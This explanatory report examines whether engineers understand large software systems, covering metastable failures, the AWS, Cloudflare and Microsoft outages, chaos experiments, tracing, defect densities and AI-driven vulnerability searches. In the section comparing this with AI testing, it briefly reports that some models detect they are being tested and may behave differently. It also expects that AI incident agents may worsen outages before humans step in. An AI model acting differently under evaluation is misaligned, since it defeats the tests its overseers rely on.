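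Operators usually run their systems above the safe load because it is much cheaper. For example, a system whose database can handle 300 requests a second can serve 3,000 if a cache (a store of recent answers) answers 90 percent of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle, and its answers arrive too late to refill the cache.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, some of them only plausible cases. They added one more from inside Twitter. At least 4 of the 15 major outages in a decade at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the survey. About 45 percent of the triggers were engineers' mistakes, such as a bad configuration or an old bug.

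Anyone could have done the arithmetic in the example beforehand, but in a real system engineers first have to notice the loop among hundreds of programs, each with its own timeouts and caches. Bronson and colleagues considered these failures much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. Researchers have since made some progress with predictive models, though an engineer still has to put the relevant loop into them. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how an engineer can build a model that predicts when a service is vulnerable, and *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simpler model that predicts whether a given system can get stuck at all.

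### How many serious failures come from simple mistakes

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) provides the best evidence that many failures of large systems can be found by reading one component. It covers a random sample of 198 serious failures that users reported in five widely used systems for storing or processing data on many machines (Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis). Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

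In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that it should have survived, and then handled it wrongly:

| What went wrong | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The code ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The code shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
| The programmer had left a note to finish the code later | 2% |
| The code failed whenever it ran, so any test of it would have shown the mistake | 23% |
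| The code failed only in more complex situations | 34% |
| The error handling was not at fault | 8% |

The mistakes in the first four rows add up to 58 percent, and programmers could have caught them with simple tests or careful reading. In one MapReduce failure, the code for handling a rare error contained a log message and the comment "TODO". When the error finally occurred, a user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to stop the stuck programs. Yuan and colleagues wrote a tool that looks for the simplest of these mistakes, and it found 121 new bugs in nine systems.

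Predicting how a system would reach the faulty code was much harder. Of all 198 failures, 77 percent required more than one event, such as a file being written and then a machine joining the system, and in 88 percent of those the order mattered. But programmers can prevent the disaster without predicting the sequence, because correct error-handling code works whatever led to the error.

These results may not apply to whole cloud companies, where overload and configuration matter more. Yuan and colleagues studied individual software packages and took their sample from bug databases, where users are less likely to report configuration mistakes.

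### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Late on October 19, 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region became unable to connect to DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address, but the DNS record for DynamoDB had become empty.

Automated programs maintain these records. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to publish. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, publish the plans. They run in separate locations, so that the others can carry on if one fails. The outage began like this:

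1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the published one, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a faster Enactor published the latest.
3. The slow Enactor relied on its earlier check and published its old plan over the new one.
4. The faster Enactor deleted plans that were much older than its own, including the one that the slow Enactor had just published. All of DynamoDB's addresses in the record disappeared with it.

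AWS had designed the automation to recover from many kinds of trouble. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the team's assumptions in a conference talk (automatic transcript published by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). The engineers knew that an old plan might replace a newer one, but considered this harmless because the next update would correct it. They had not imagined a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it. The next update should have repaired even that, but each update also saved a pointer to the previous plan so that operators could go back to it. The code could not handle the previous plan being missing, so every Enactor got stuck.

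The delay occurred because one of the three Enactors failed several times in a row to get a lock that all three compete for. If each had an equal chance, a particular Enactor would lose *k* times in a row with probability (2/3)^*k*, which is 1.7 percent for 10 attempts and about 5 in a million for 30. The real chances may have been different, but automation that runs all day in every region makes a very large number of attempts. Howard said that a unit test could run a million times without producing the sequence that caused the failure.

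Hochstein (2025), in *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident*, counts five mechanisms that contributed to the outage: the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer. Engineers had added each one to make the system more reliable or easier to reason about. The outage was mostly an emergent failure, although the code that couldn't handle a missing plan looks like the ordinary mistakes that Yuan and colleagues found. The team later built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design did not have the race. Small changes over the years had introduced it, so someone could have understood the original design perfectly and still been wrong about the running system.

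The engineers identified DNS as the source of the trouble after 50 minutes. They spent 15 minutes sorting through hundreds of alarms, one of which pointed directly at the cause. They restored the records after a little over two and a half hours, but they still did not know exactly what the race was. Nearly six hours after the outage began, they finished turning off the automation in every region, in case the same thing happened elsewhere. By October 22 they had found and fixed the race.

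The outage continued after the records were restored. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, has a program that manages the physical servers and holds a temporary lease on each one. The program needs DynamoDB to renew the leases, and many had expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB came back, the program had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out before it could finish, and each failure added work to its queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure. AWS had no established procedure for it. After trying several remedies, the engineers limited new work and restarted some of the program's machines, and the leases recovered about three hours after DynamoDB did. Knock-on problems lasted until the afternoon.

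AWS published its written explanation three days after the outage, compared with four months for a similarly large outage in 2023. Gergely noted in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that the explanation left out why one Enactor was so slow and why the clean-up deleted records that were in use. Howard's talk answered most of this some weeks later, but did not explain why one Enactor lost the lock so many times, which may have been bad luck.

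### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors. On November 18, 2025, visitors to many sites saw only an error page, and Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed explanation the same day.

One of Cloudflare's programs estimates whether each request comes from a bot. It uses a file that lists the *features*, or traits, on which to base the estimate. A database query generates a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to all its machines. At 11:05 UTC that day, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of tables they could already access. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. After the change, it also returned the columns of an underlying copy of the table, and the file more than doubled in size.

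The program that read the file had room for 200 features. Cloudflare normally used about 60, so its engineers had reason to think the limit was generous. The new file had more than 200 (Cloudflare doesn't say exactly how the number grew from about 60), and the newer version of the program crashed. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a score of zero, so some customers' sites blocked real visitors as bots.

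The permissions change worked as intended, and the query had worked until then. The query relied on behaviour that nobody had promised, as Hyrum's law predicts. But the program detected that the file was too large and could have kept using the previous one. This outage was therefore closer than Amazon's to an ordinary bug whose effects spread.

Customers saw the first errors at 11:28, and by 13:37 Cloudflare's engineers were confident that the file was the trigger. They were updating the database gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database generated it, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This made them suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, also went down by coincidence. After identifying the file, the engineers put an older one back, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. The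 published explanation includes the query and the code that crashed.

### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, many people lost access to their email and other Microsoft 365 services. In its report eight days later, Microsoft (2026) blamed a defect in Windows that affected only a configuration used by its email service. Three conditions together exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat program Teams had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft wrote that this combination was within normal limits and would have been harmless without the defect.

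Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports that as servers stopped responding, the system automatically moved traffic elsewhere, which led to a "cascading failure". One component contained the fault, so the failure was not strictly emergent. But the bug had been there for months, and the engineers apparently had no reason to suspect it until all three conditions occurred together.

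### Outages without a public explanation

None of the three companies predicted its outage, but each gave a fairly detailed explanation within eight days. These cases make such explanations look more common than they are, because the outages are well known partly for their good reports, and because cloud companies have many paying customers who demand an explanation.

Other outages remain unexplained in public. Huang and colleagues listed part of the trigger, or of what sustained the overload, as "unspecified" in 5 of the 21 failures they took from public reports. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) describes a Verizon failure in January that produced more than 2.3 million user reports, but gives no cause, only the company's statement that it saw no sign of a cyberattack. By contrast, Google traced a long outage of its Gemini chatbot in June to the design of one database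 index. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, lists nine outages from a single week in November 2026, including one at Microsoft. Bank executives and the National Security Agency reportedly told Congress that fixes for security holes had caused the outages, but Hochstein found explicit reporting of such work for only one of them, at the agency itself.

Outsiders can't tell how many outages a company's own engineers never explain, because a company may know a cause without publishing it. The study by Yuan and colleagues can't settle this either, since it included only failures that developers had confirmed and resolved. Those failures could usually be explained. The logs recorded every triggering event in 84 percent of them, and programmers could reproduce 77 percent with a small automated test.

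The sample also suggests which failures engineers are least likely to be able to explain. About a quarter of the failures did not happen every time, even with the same events in the same order. The hardest to reproduce were races between parts of one program, where adding a single log message can change the timing enough to make the failure disappear. If such a failure happens once and the logs are poor, engineers may never find its cause.

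Engineers can often end an outage before they understand its cause. AWS restored DynamoDB's addresses before anyone had identified the race condition, and then turned off the automation that might repeat it. This is enough when a company can undo the damage and tolerate one failure, but not when engineers must show in advance that a failure will never happen. Step 3 of the argument about AI assumes they can show this for written software.

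## Learning how running software behaves by experiment and measurement

Engineers who can't predict how a service will respond to a fault can cause the fault on purpose and watch what happens. Netflix has long run a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down randomly chosen machines that are serving customers. It runs only during working hours, so that engineers are around if something breaks. According to *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), Netflix's engineers came to design all their services to survive the loss of a machine.

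Basiri and colleagues at Netflix named this practice *chaos engineering* and gave it a method. It means experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand rough conditions in production, when real customers are using it. They argued that specifications of distributed systems are always incomplete in practice, and that such systems are too large for anyone to specify every service and work out from that how the whole system behaves. Netflix's engineers also changed its code and settings hundreds of times a day, so their confidence in earlier results soon faded. They therefore checked whether customers could still watch videos, rather than whether each service matched its specification.

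### How a chaos experiment works

An experiment goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a measure of normal service that reflects what customers experience. Netflix counts how many videos start each second, which follows much the same curve every day.
2. State the hypothesis that a particular fault will not change this measure.
3. Pick two small random groups of users, and inject the fault for only one of them. The other is the control group.
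4. Compare the two groups.
5. If the users with the fault suffer, stop and fix the weakness. Otherwise, try more users or a worse fault.

Suppose the delivery app's home page gets restaurant suggestions for each customer from a recommendation service. If the service doesn't respond within two seconds, the page falls back on a list of popular restaurants. The team once switched the service off and the popular list appeared, so they believe the fallback works. To find out what happens when the service is slow but still running, they now add 0.9 seconds to every call to it.

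They put 1 percent of users in each group. Each group has its own server, which receives 20 evenly spaced requests a second. After a minute, the control group's server has delivered 1,194 of 1,200 pages (99.5 percent), but the other server has delivered only about 600.

The server has ten threads for recommendations, so it can wait for ten answers at a time, and it rejects any further requests. An answer normally takes 0.1 seconds, so 20 requests a second keep 20 × 0.1 = 2 threads busy. With the delay, an answer takes one second and the server would need 20 threads, so half the customers get an error. The fallback never starts, because every answer arrives within the two-second timeout. If the engineers shorten the timeout to 0.2 seconds, a slow call will occupy a thread for only that long, so four threads will be enough and customers will see the popular restaurants.

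Smaller effects take longer to detect. If each group makes *n* requests and a share *p* normally succeed, the difference between the groups varies by chance with a standard error of

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

After one minute that is 0.29 percentage points, so the engineers could easily miss a drop of half a point. After half an hour it is 0.05 points, and the same drop would be obvious.

### What Netflix found

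*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the platform Netflix built for these experiments. The platform automatically stops an experiment that affects too many customers, and it limits all concurrent experiments to a combined 5 percent of the traffic in a region. In one experiment, much like the example above, a delay of about 900 milliseconds used up a service's threads because the timeout was too long for the number of threads. The remedy was to shorten the timeout. Other experiments revealed more wrong timeouts, and services that were more critical to the business than their owners had intended.

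The paper doesn't count the weaknesses or estimate how many outages the platform prevented, so it is hard to say how much the method helps. At first, few teams used the platform regularly. The central team then wrote software that generated experiments from each service's configuration. Someone still had to check whether each apparent weakness was real, which was slow and tedious. Netflix already had the configuration information, but nobody had gathered it in one place. Doing so also exposed some inconsistent timeouts before anyone had run an experiment.

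A successful experiment covers only the fault that engineers injected. In one experiment at Netflix, the system coped well when a service returned errors. But Netflix also had an incident in which none of that service's servers were listed in the directory that other programs use to find them, and the platform for running experiments couldn't imitate that kind of failure. A fault that affects few people can also escape notice. If one rare brand of television stops playing videos, the total number of videos started hardly changes.

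Netflix may not be typical. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing about chaos engineering, found that many sources discuss measures of normal service and hypotheses, but surprisingly few discuss experimenting in production.

### How engineers follow a failure to its cause

Engineers learn from an experiment or a complaint that something is wrong. To find out why, they need *observability*, a term from control theory. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kálmán called a system observable if someone can work out its internal state by recording its outputs. For example, someone who records a train's position over time can calculate its speed, but someone who records only its speed can't work out its position without knowing where it started.

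Software engineers use the word more loosely. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines observability as the ability to ask questions about a system from the outside without knowing its inner workings, including questions about problems nobody expected. *Monitoring* usually means watching for problems that engineers did expect, for instance by sending an alert if more than 2 percent of orders fail. With good observability, an engineer can go on to ask whether the failed orders came from the same version of the app or passed through the same server, even if nobody planned for that question. (Companies that sell these tools often use the two words interchangeably.)

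Engineers mostly work with three kinds of data. A *metric* is a number measured over time, such as failed orders per minute. A *log* is a series of timestamped messages. A *trace* is the path of a single request through all the services that handle it. It consists of *spans*, each of which records when one piece of work started and ended.

Suppose a metric shows that some customers of the delivery app wait more than two seconds to check out. An engineer opens the trace of one slow request:

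| Span | Start (ms) | End (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 0 | 2,140 |
| Checkout service | 10 | 2,130 |
| Basket service | 20 | 60 |
| Price service | 70 | 2,120 |
| Voucher database, first try | 80 | 1,080 |
| Voucher database, second try | 1,080 | 2,080 |
| Voucher database, third try | 2,080 | 2,110 |

Almost all the time was spent on two tries that hit a one-second timeout. The spans also show that those two tries went to the same server and the third went to another. The other slow requests used that first server too. The engineer reads in that server's log that its disk is full. She finds thousands of debugging files on the disk, looks up the program that wrote them, and sees that a programmer forgot to turn debugging off in that morning's release.

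Without a trace, it can be very difficult to find out why a large system is slow. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, a summary of Google's 2010 paper on its tracing system, gives the example of an engineer who wants to know why web search is slow. The engineer may not know which services web search uses, and almost certainly doesn't know all of them in detail. The cause may even be an unrelated program on the same machine. Another set of notes on the paper says one Google advertising team estimated that Dapper's data had helped it cut delays roughly a hundredfold.

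But a trace only shows where the time went. According to a 2014 commentary on the Dapper paper, the system was good for finding the slow part but was not meant for finding the root cause. In the example, the engineer still needed the log and the source code. Dapper also recorded only a sample of requests, so a failure that happened once might not be recorded.

### How this compares with testing an AI model

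AI companies also learn about their models by testing them. They might give a model thousands of requests for dangerous information and count how often it helps. Chaos experiments and tests of AI models both sample a system's behaviour, so neither can show that something never happens. If *n* independent trials all succeed, one can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 36,000 successes, that limit is 1 in 12,000, so a service that handles ten million orders a day could still fail on more than 800 of them. The limit holds only if future orders resemble the ones in the test.

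The fact that engineers experiment on systems they wrote is therefore evidence against step 3 of the argument about AI, that inspecting written software can determine what it will do. The people who run systems as large as Netflix's say that inspecting those systems can't do this in practice.

Engineers still understand their systems better than AI developers understand neural networks. The delivery app's engineers knew that the page had a fallback, a two-second timeout and ten threads. They therefore knew which experiment was worth running, and could have predicted the result if someone had thought to do the arithmetic. People who test a language model have no comparable list of parts, and mostly choose their questions based on what users might ask and what has gone wrong before. Some models also detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently from usual.

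The difference is even larger after a surprising result. The app's engineers could find the mechanism, change one number and repeat the experiment. When a language model gives a harmful answer, its developers can usually find at most part of the mechanism, and further training to correct it may also change answers they wanted to keep.

### When AI agents handle the incidents

Engineers have traditionally taken turns being on call to investigate failures at any hour. AI agents now do part of this work. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer reports that the company's model Claude responds first when the system that tests and releases the company's code fails, and posts an analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent that diagnosed a failure in Amazon's coding tool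 Kiro in under 14 minutes, before 3 a.m. on a Sunday. About 97 percent of the agent's actions only read data, and a human decided what to do about the failure.

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, wants agents to go further and fix what they can, calling a human only for a new kind of problem. Tane is building a company on this idea. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), the founder of a monitoring company says he would let an agent take the on-call shift now, but would not have six months earlier.

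Palcuie's *Can Claude Fix Itself?* gives a mixed account of using Claude to keep Anthropic's service running. One New Year's Eve, Claude investigated a burst of errors and found that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images. They belonged to a batch of about 4,000 similar new accounts, and Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug. But when the servers lose a cache of earlier calculations and have to redo them, the number of requests appears to jump. Claude repeatedly blamed rising demand and recommended more servers, and Palcuie thinks a new engineer would believe that diagnosis.

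Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, worries that engineers will no longer learn to catch such mistakes. They learn how a system behaves largely by dealing with routine incidents, which agents are taking over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983: automation deprives operators of practice but leaves them responsible for the abnormal cases, so they need more training than before. Kalache predicts that most incidents will end sooner and the complex ones will last much longer. The proposed remedy is to practise on simulated outages, as airline pilots do on simulated engine failures. (Kalache's employer helped to develop such a simulator.)

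Palcuie shares the worry about skills but hopes engineers will use the time they save to prevent failures. Engineers can also ask an agent to explain how it reached its diagnosis, although Kalache doubts that people learn much this way without practice. One could also argue, more radically, that if agents keep improving, even a well-practised engineer probably won't be able to solve the incidents that agents can't.

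That may turn out to be true, but engineers also need to notice when an agent is wrong. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) cites research in which people did much better with a correct AI diagnosis than without AI, and much worse with a misleading one. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Hochstein expects agents to one day make a difficult incident worse before any human gets involved. The engineers will then have to understand both the original failure and everything the agents did.

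Nobody seems to have measured whether engineers are losing these skills. The average time they take to resolve an incident would be a misleading measure, because it also depends on how hard the incidents are. Suppose a team has 90 routine incidents that take 20 minutes each and 10 hard ones that take five hours each, for an average of 48 minutes. If agents take over the routine incidents, the engineers' average rises to five hours even if they are as skilled as before. Simulated outages would allow a fairer test, because engineers with and without recent practice could work on the same failure.

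## Defects left in shipped software and what they show

Engineers investigate a failure once somebody notices it, but a program can also contain mistakes that haven't caused a failure yet, or that caused one nobody reported. A mistake still in the code at release is a *residual defect*. When a large program has many of them, its engineers don't seem to understand it.

*Defect density* is the number of known defects per thousand lines of code. If the delivery app has 200,000 lines and its engineers learn of 120 defects in the year after a release, the density is 120/200 = 0.6 defects per thousand lines. This includes only the defects somebody found. Engineers usually remove those, so they can only estimate how many remain. A low density may therefore mean that the code is good, that few people use it, or that nobody looked very hard for defects.

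### Defect densities from the 1980s to the 2010s

In the programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004), Steve McConnell put the industry average at 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered software. The studies behind that range date from 1981 to 2003 and don't share a definition of an error. He also gave 1992 figures for Microsoft's applications division, which found 10 to 20 defects per thousand lines during in-house testing and 0.5 in the released product.

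Coverity, which sold a program for finding common mistakes in source code, published defect densities for 2013 based on that program's warnings. The lowest well-known figure is for the Space Shuttle's flight software. Charles Fishman reported in the 1996 magazine article "They Write the Right Stuff" that the three most recent versions, each 420,000 lines long, had one known error apiece.

| Software | Date | What counted as a defect | Per thousand lines |
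|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered software in general | 1981–2003 | Errors, with a different definition in each study | 1–25 |
| Microsoft applications | 1992 | Defects in the released product | 0.5 |
| Proprietary C and C++ programs | 2013 | Warnings from Coverity's program | 0.72 |
| Open-source C and C++ programs | 2013 | Warnings from Coverity's program | 0.59 |
| Space Shuttle flight software | 1996 | Known errors in a delivered version | 0.002 |

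These figures are historical, and the rows aren't really comparable. Coverity's program could flag a mistake that no user had encountered, but it could not detect that someone had typed €487 in the discount function instead of €478.

To keep defect density low, the shuttle's programmers relied on a specification that, according to Fishman, ran to 40,000 pages, including 2,500 for a 6,366-line change that let the shuttle navigate by satellite. Even so, a software fault delayed the first launch in 1981, when the backup computer could not synchronize with the main ones. John Garman, a NASA engineer, later explained that earlier changes had created a 1 in 67 chance of this failure each time the computers were switched on.

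### What AI-driven searches found in 2026

In 2026, AI models began to find residual defects in very large numbers. Most of the published results concern *vulnerabilities*, which are defects that an attacker could exploit. In April, Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

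The oldest bug Claude Mythos Preview had found at that time had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an outsider crash a machine over the network. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces it to two mistakes in the code that tracks which data has arrived. One piece of code checked only one end of a range of numbers, which was usually harmless. Another assumed that two conditions could never both be true, but with extreme numbers they could. About a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, costing less than $20,000 in total, turned up this bug and several dozen other findings.

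By November, Anthropic's models had produced far more findings than people could check. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but maintainers didn't necessarily agree. The firms' total includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, and 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an "acknowledged" report as one that a maintainer has answered. Anthropic doesn't publish the number that maintainers confirmed. The 629 patches, 12 percent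 of the reports, are closer to a minimum for that number, since a maintainer may accept a report before fixing the bug.

The models did less well on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to the security company VulnCheck, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability that Stenberg rated low in severity. Anthropic later offered maintainers a service that sends them findings no human has reviewed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts 34 published reports from this service to curl, 19 of which the project decided were not vulnerabilities.

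Results vary this much partly because companies filter findings differently before anyone else sees them. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) reports that the network security company Palo Alto Networks had about 30 percent false positives across its products when it used several models, though the rate fell once the models had more information about the code. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Results also depend on the kind of bug, since a testing tool can automatically detect when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues had earlier sent the Firefox developers 112 bugs found by an older model, and all of them were real.

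Reviewers disagreed with the models more often about how serious a bug was than about whether it was real. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 1,587 of them were real and that 1,094, or 69 percent of the real ones, kept a high or critical rating.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, reported 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that could let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. Finding and confirming the flaws and generating patches cost $1.2 million. OpenNET's Russian-language report *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) adds that AI agents first picked out the 2.8 million lines where such flaws seemed most likely, about 7 percent of the kernel. The agents found 1,724 vulnerabilities there, including the 948, and people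 checked the demonstrations and patches at the end.

That is 0.62 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. The agents chose this code because it looked risky, so the figure isn't a valid estimate for the whole kernel. Dividing the same 1,724 vulnerabilities by all 40 million lines gives 0.04 per thousand, which is a minimum for the kernel as it stood. Both figures exclude defects that aren't security problems.

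Kernel developers are also fixing more vulnerabilities per release. The number was approaching 2,000 in September, after several years at about 500 (TechSpot, 2026). Asked whether these were new vulnerabilities or fixed ones, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, answered "Fixed", according to another Russian report, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). He also joked that some random tools had recently become a little better at finding bugs. More defects became known because people searched better, and most of them had presumably been there all along.

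### Estimating how many defects a search missed

Software engineers can use a method called *capture-recapture* to estimate how many defects reviewers have missed. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and see how many have marks. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 defects in a program and another, working separately, finds 20, including 10 that the first also found. The second reviewer found a third of the first one's defects. If those were typical, the second reviewer found about a third of all the defects, so there are about 60. Together the reviewers found 40, which leaves about 20.

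A November 2026 test by the company Echo provides numbers for a similar estimate. Echo had three models, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, search the same versions of three open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that no user could reach, 121 distinct potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and 1 by all three.

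The *Chao2* estimator, which the statistician Anne Chao developed for counting animals and species, uses the issues found once and twice to estimate how many nobody found. If *t* searchers find *S* distinct issues, *Q*₁ of them found by exactly one searcher and *Q*₂ by exactly two, the estimated total is

*N* = *S* + ((*t* − 1)/*t*) × *Q*₁² / (2*Q*₂).

For Echo's test, this gives

121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 288.

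The models would then have missed about 167 issues, more than they found.

The calculation is simplest if every model has the same chance *p* of finding any given issue. The 100 issues found by only one model average 33.3 per model, and the 20 found by exactly two average 6.7 for each of the three possible pairs, a fifth as many. This fivefold drop with each additional model implies that *p* is one in six. The expected number of issues found by all three models is then 1.3, and the actual number was 1. By the same ratio, the number that no model found should be five times 33.3, or about 167.

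In reality some issues are surely harder to find than others. The formula allows for this, but then gives a minimum for the average total. It still needs several assumptions:

- The code stayed the same while the models searched it.
- Echo recognized correctly when two reports described the same issue.
- For any given issue, each model had the same chance of finding it, and one model's success didn't affect another's.
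- All 121 issues were real.

The third assumption is doubtful. Mythos found the most issues overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project. If each model tends to find bugs the others miss, their findings overlap less than those of independent searchers would, and the estimate is too high. If the models all tend to find the same easy bugs, the estimate is too low. Even if every assumption held, chance alone would give a 95 percent interval of about 210 to 420.

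False positives could matter even more, since two models are less likely to report the same false issue than to find the same real one. If 30 of the 100 issues found by one model were not real, 91 issues would remain and the estimate would fall from 288 to 173. If 50 were not real, the estimate would fall to 113, which is fewer than the 121 issues Echo started with. Echo had already tried to remove false positives, but it ran automated tests meant to demonstrate the issues only on the 55 rated high or critical. Those tests confirmed 31 at high severity.

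Echo is also a vendor. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes it as a software supply chain company, and its co-founder used the results to argue that companies need more than scanning, including a continuous supply of fixes. Echo has not named the projects because their maintainers are still dealing with the reports. The estimate of 288 is best treated as a worked example of how much three good searches could miss. It covers only vulnerabilities that these models had some chance of finding, not ordinary bugs.

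Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days, down from 90, before the company publishes a serious vulnerability, partly because different models increasingly find the same bugs. That overlap seems to be the opposite of what Echo found, but both can be right. Many people now search popular projects, and if each independent search has a one in six chance of finding a bug, ten searches have an 84 percent chance of finding it at least once.

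Even when overlap is low, models may still be able to recognize bugs that other models found. The Decoder reported that when the security company AISLE showed eight models the code containing a FreeBSD bug that Anthropic had publicized, all eight caught it. The overlap may be low because models look in different places when they search a whole project.

### What a defect implies about understanding

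A defect shows that a program does something its engineers didn't want, but not what, if anything, they misunderstood. An engineer who types 487 for 478 may understand the code and know the correct discount. If an engineer raises the trade discount without knowing that the sales report divides by 0.9, which assumes a 10% discount, they have a wrong belief about another part of the program. If a delivery app keeps the tip when a customer cancels, the problem may be a missing requirement. The programmer wrote the refund rule before the app had tips, and nobody decided what should happen to them, so knowing the code better would not have helped.

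A Linux bug that Sean Heelan found with OpenAI's model o3 is a clear case of a wrong belief. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes a function that discards a user's record. Whoever wrote it apparently assumed that a second function would replace the record or that nothing would use it again, but neither is always true. The mistake can be seen only by reading both functions and the code that runs after them.

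An engineer's belief about code can be true at first and become false as the software changes. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reproduces the note a programmer wrote when adding the faulty code. In it, the programmer explained that the 112 bytes set aside were enough for the largest operation the code had to store, and promised to add file locking "soon". The space was apparently enough for the operations the code handled then, but not for everything that came later. Carlini and colleagues found a similar history in FFmpeg, a library for processing video. In 2003, its programmers used a particular number to mean "none", although a real item could in principle have the same number. This became a vulnerability only in 2010, when someone reorganized the code. According to Anthropic, automated tests later ran the faulty line five million times without exposing the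 flaw. Whoever made the 2010 change didn't know enough to make it safely, even if they could explain every line of the code.

The evidence on how common each kind of mistake is comes mostly from old studies. In a 1975 paper, Albert Endres of IBM classified 432 errors that testers had found in an operating system in the early 1970s. Endres attributed 46 percent to how programmers had understood the problem or communicated about it, 38 percent to how they had turned a solution into code, and 16 percent to textual slips such as wrong messages or missing comments. About 85 percent of the errors affected only one module, although a fault inside one module can still come from a wrong belief about another.

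Robyn Lutz (1993) studied 387 errors found late in testing the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Very few were coding mistakes inside a single module. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft came mostly from requirements that didn't match what the system needed and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system. These results probably differ from Endres's because earlier tests had already removed most of the slips. If so, misunderstandings make up a larger share of the defects that survive until release than of the mistakes programmers make day to day.

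Data on the Linux kernel point the same way. Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?*, an analysis of 125,000 kernel bugs by a venture capital firm, found that bugs stayed hidden for 2.1 years on average, and race conditions for more than twice as long as other types. A race condition usually involves a wrong belief about what other code may do at the same moment, while a typing mistake is often visible on the line itself. (The true average is longer, because a bug that nobody has found yet can't be in the data.)

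Simple mistakes also survive in shipped software, including many that Yuan and colleagues found in error-handling code. One programmer who left a "TODO" comment there knew the code was incomplete. A count of defects therefore doesn't measure how much engineers fail to understand, and none of these studies reliably shows what proportion of defects in large modern systems comes from misunderstanding.

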